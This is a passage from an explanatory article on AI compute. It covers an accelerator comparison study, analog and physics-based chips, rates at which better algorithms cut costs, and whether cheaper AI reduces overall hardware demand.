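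High idle power weakens the case for some alternatives to GPUs. The GPUs drew 20% of their rated power when idle, compared with 30% for Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. If a machine draws its full rated power when working but is busy only half the time, idling at 80% makes it use 1.8 times as much energy per token as it would if it were always busy. Idling at 20% makes it use 1.2 times as much. The researchers calculated that Cerebras's CS-3 must be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

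The power figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers read the GPUs' power from Nvidia's and AMD's own monitoring tools but measured the electricity supplied to the whole system for Cerebras and SambaNova. They also measured SambaNova's power on the older SN-30, because they had only online access to the SN-40.

A Cerebras wafer probably does save a great deal of energy on communication, but less than the study reports. The study's figure is that moving data 161 millimetres across the wafer takes 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s. But its printed formula divides power by time, whereas energy is power multiplied by time. The figures from Dayo and colleagues given earlier imply that sending data across a circuit board takes only about 2,000 times as much energy as sending it along a short wire within a die, and a wire across a wafer should use more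 energy than a short one.

Software was the largest practical obstacle. Groq's system could take more than 4,500 seconds to prepare a program. The researchers spent about a year and a half getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks, and they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Developers who change models every few months would get limited use from such a chip, even if it ran one model several times as fast.

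The comparison also omits Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and uses old versions of Gaudi and TPU, so a buyer in late 2026 can't use it to determine which accelerator is best. It shows that on-chip memory gives a large speed advantage for small models and few users, and that the advantage shrinks as models and batches grow.

### Computing with the physics of circuits

A more radical proposal is to stop forcing circuits to behave digitally. In an analog chip, for example, a component's conductance (how easily current flows through it) can represent a weight G, and a voltage V can represent an input. The current through the component is G × V. If several such currents flow into one wire, they add up by themselves:

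total current = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

The circuit performs multiply-and-add, the main operation in a neural network, without moving the weights. This could save much of the energy that digital chips spend on fetching them, but the results are noisy because real currents are never exact.

*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, from July 2025, generalises this idea. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) It argues that digital chips waste energy by forcing their arithmetic circuits to have no memory of earlier inputs, pass signals in one direction only, give the same answer every time and keep to a shared clock. Physics-based chips would drop some of these requirements and use the circuit's natural behaviour to do part of the calculation. Neural networks are a promising use for such chips because they tolerate noise and can often work with very low-precision numbers.

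The "compute crisis" in the title rests on three main pieces of evidence:

- Data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and might use 260 by 2026, about 6% of US demand.
- The largest training runs may cost more than $1 billion by 2027.
- Shrinking transistors no longer lets chips run faster at the same power density.

The first two show that people are using more computing, not that each unit is getting more expensive. Electricity use rising 30% in three years while AI compute more than doubles every year suggests, if anything, that efficiency is improving. The third is a real limit, but computing per dollar has kept rising despite it.

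Engineers have built small versions of several such devices. One is an Ising machine, which searches for the best arrangement of many linked on-off variables. A prototype with 1,440 variables solved problems more than 1,000 times as fast as software on ordinary CPUs. Prototypes often lose this advantage on larger problems, because moving data on and off the chip takes too long. Another Ising chip used 10 to 100 times less energy than CPUs. An optical neural network classified data with less than one detected photon per multiplication.

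Other gains are only predictions. The paper cites a forecast that oscillator-based machines would beat a GPU at about 150 variables, mathematical results suggesting that noisy analog circuits could speed up linear algebra, and a "potentially" million-fold energy saving from networks of self-adjusting resistors. It gives no example of a large language model running faster or more cheaply than on a current accelerator.

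Even a perfect analog circuit would speed up only part of the work. If it takes over a share x of the running time, the whole task can run at most 1/(1 − x) times as fast. At x = 0.8, the limit is fivefold, and the system still needs a digital chip for the remaining fifth. The paper suggests redesigning algorithms to raise x, as researchers did for GPUs over many years. It also predicted more demonstrations of an advantage over standard hardware by mid-2027. Seven of its 14 authors work at Normal Computing, which develops such chips, so they have an interest in the prediction.

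### How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Better algorithms can reduce the number of operations without new hardware. Developers might find a more efficient model design, better training data or a way to teach a small model to match a large one. Estimates of these gains measure different things.

| Source | What fell | Rate of fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute needed for a given level of ability | about 6× |
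| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of running a model at a given level of performance | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* | Cost of a given benchmark score | 13× |

Only the first figure is meant to isolate algorithms. The two price figures also include cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. If computing per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year and providers pass all of it on, hardware accounts for a small part of the 13-fold fall, leaving a factor of 8.7. Some of that comes from better algorithms and some from better software on the same chips. The rest may come from lower profit margins or companies selling at a loss to win customers.

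Roodman and Bye calculated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games and 16 to 19 on mathematics.

The cost of a given score also falls fastest when an ability is new, dropping 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One suggested explanation is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In that case, the later rate may be a better guide to technical progress.

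The measured fall in cost depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and 3.2-fold on another. The cost of reaching a benchmark score is also easier to reduce than the cost of a finished piece of work, which may need repeated attempts and a person to check the result.

### Whether cheaper results reduce the demand for hardware

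The effect on hardware depends on two quantities:

total compute = compute per task × number of tasks

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a fixed task. A company that classifies the same number of documents every day can switch to a smaller model each year and use fewer chips. Epoch AI expects this to ease any shortage, because everyday users could move to cheaper models that soon match today's best models. Kimi K2.6, for instance, has about the same overall benchmark score as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025, and its output costs 7.5 times less than that of the newer GPT-5.5.

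But lower costs also make new uses worthwhile, which economists call a rebound. Coding agents are the clearest example, since they read and write far more text than a person chatting does. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that run models for customers. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. The number of people using AI has also grown, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

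Better algorithms often give users better answers instead of lower bills. Large providers have kept the nominal price of most subscriptions about the same, according to Epoch AI, while the models behind them have improved. Training has followed a similar pattern. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, developers could have matched the previous year's best model with a sixth of its compute. Instead, from 2020 to 2025, they increased training compute about fivefold each year and built more capable models.

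So far, AI use has grown faster than efficiency, so total compute has still risen. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Tokens processed have grown about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a fixed model has grown 3.4-fold. If companies used a steady share of that capacity, compute per token must have fallen by a factor of about 2.9 a year. Without that reduction, capacity would have had to grow tenfold a year to process the same number of tokens.

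Anthropic credits better algorithms for much of its models' recent improvement, yet its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

These figures rule out only the prediction that better algorithms would by now have reduced the total amount of hardware companies buy. They don't prove that lower costs caused the growth. Models also became more capable, and investors paid for data centres in anticipation of future demand, so some of the increase would have happened without any fall in cost.

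If the cost of using an AI ability that is two years old falls 4.7-fold a year, its use must grow 4.7-fold a year to keep spending on it level. Few uses can grow that fast for long, so spending on most established tasks should eventually fall. Demand for hardware can then keep growing only if developers keep finding new tasks that people will pay for.
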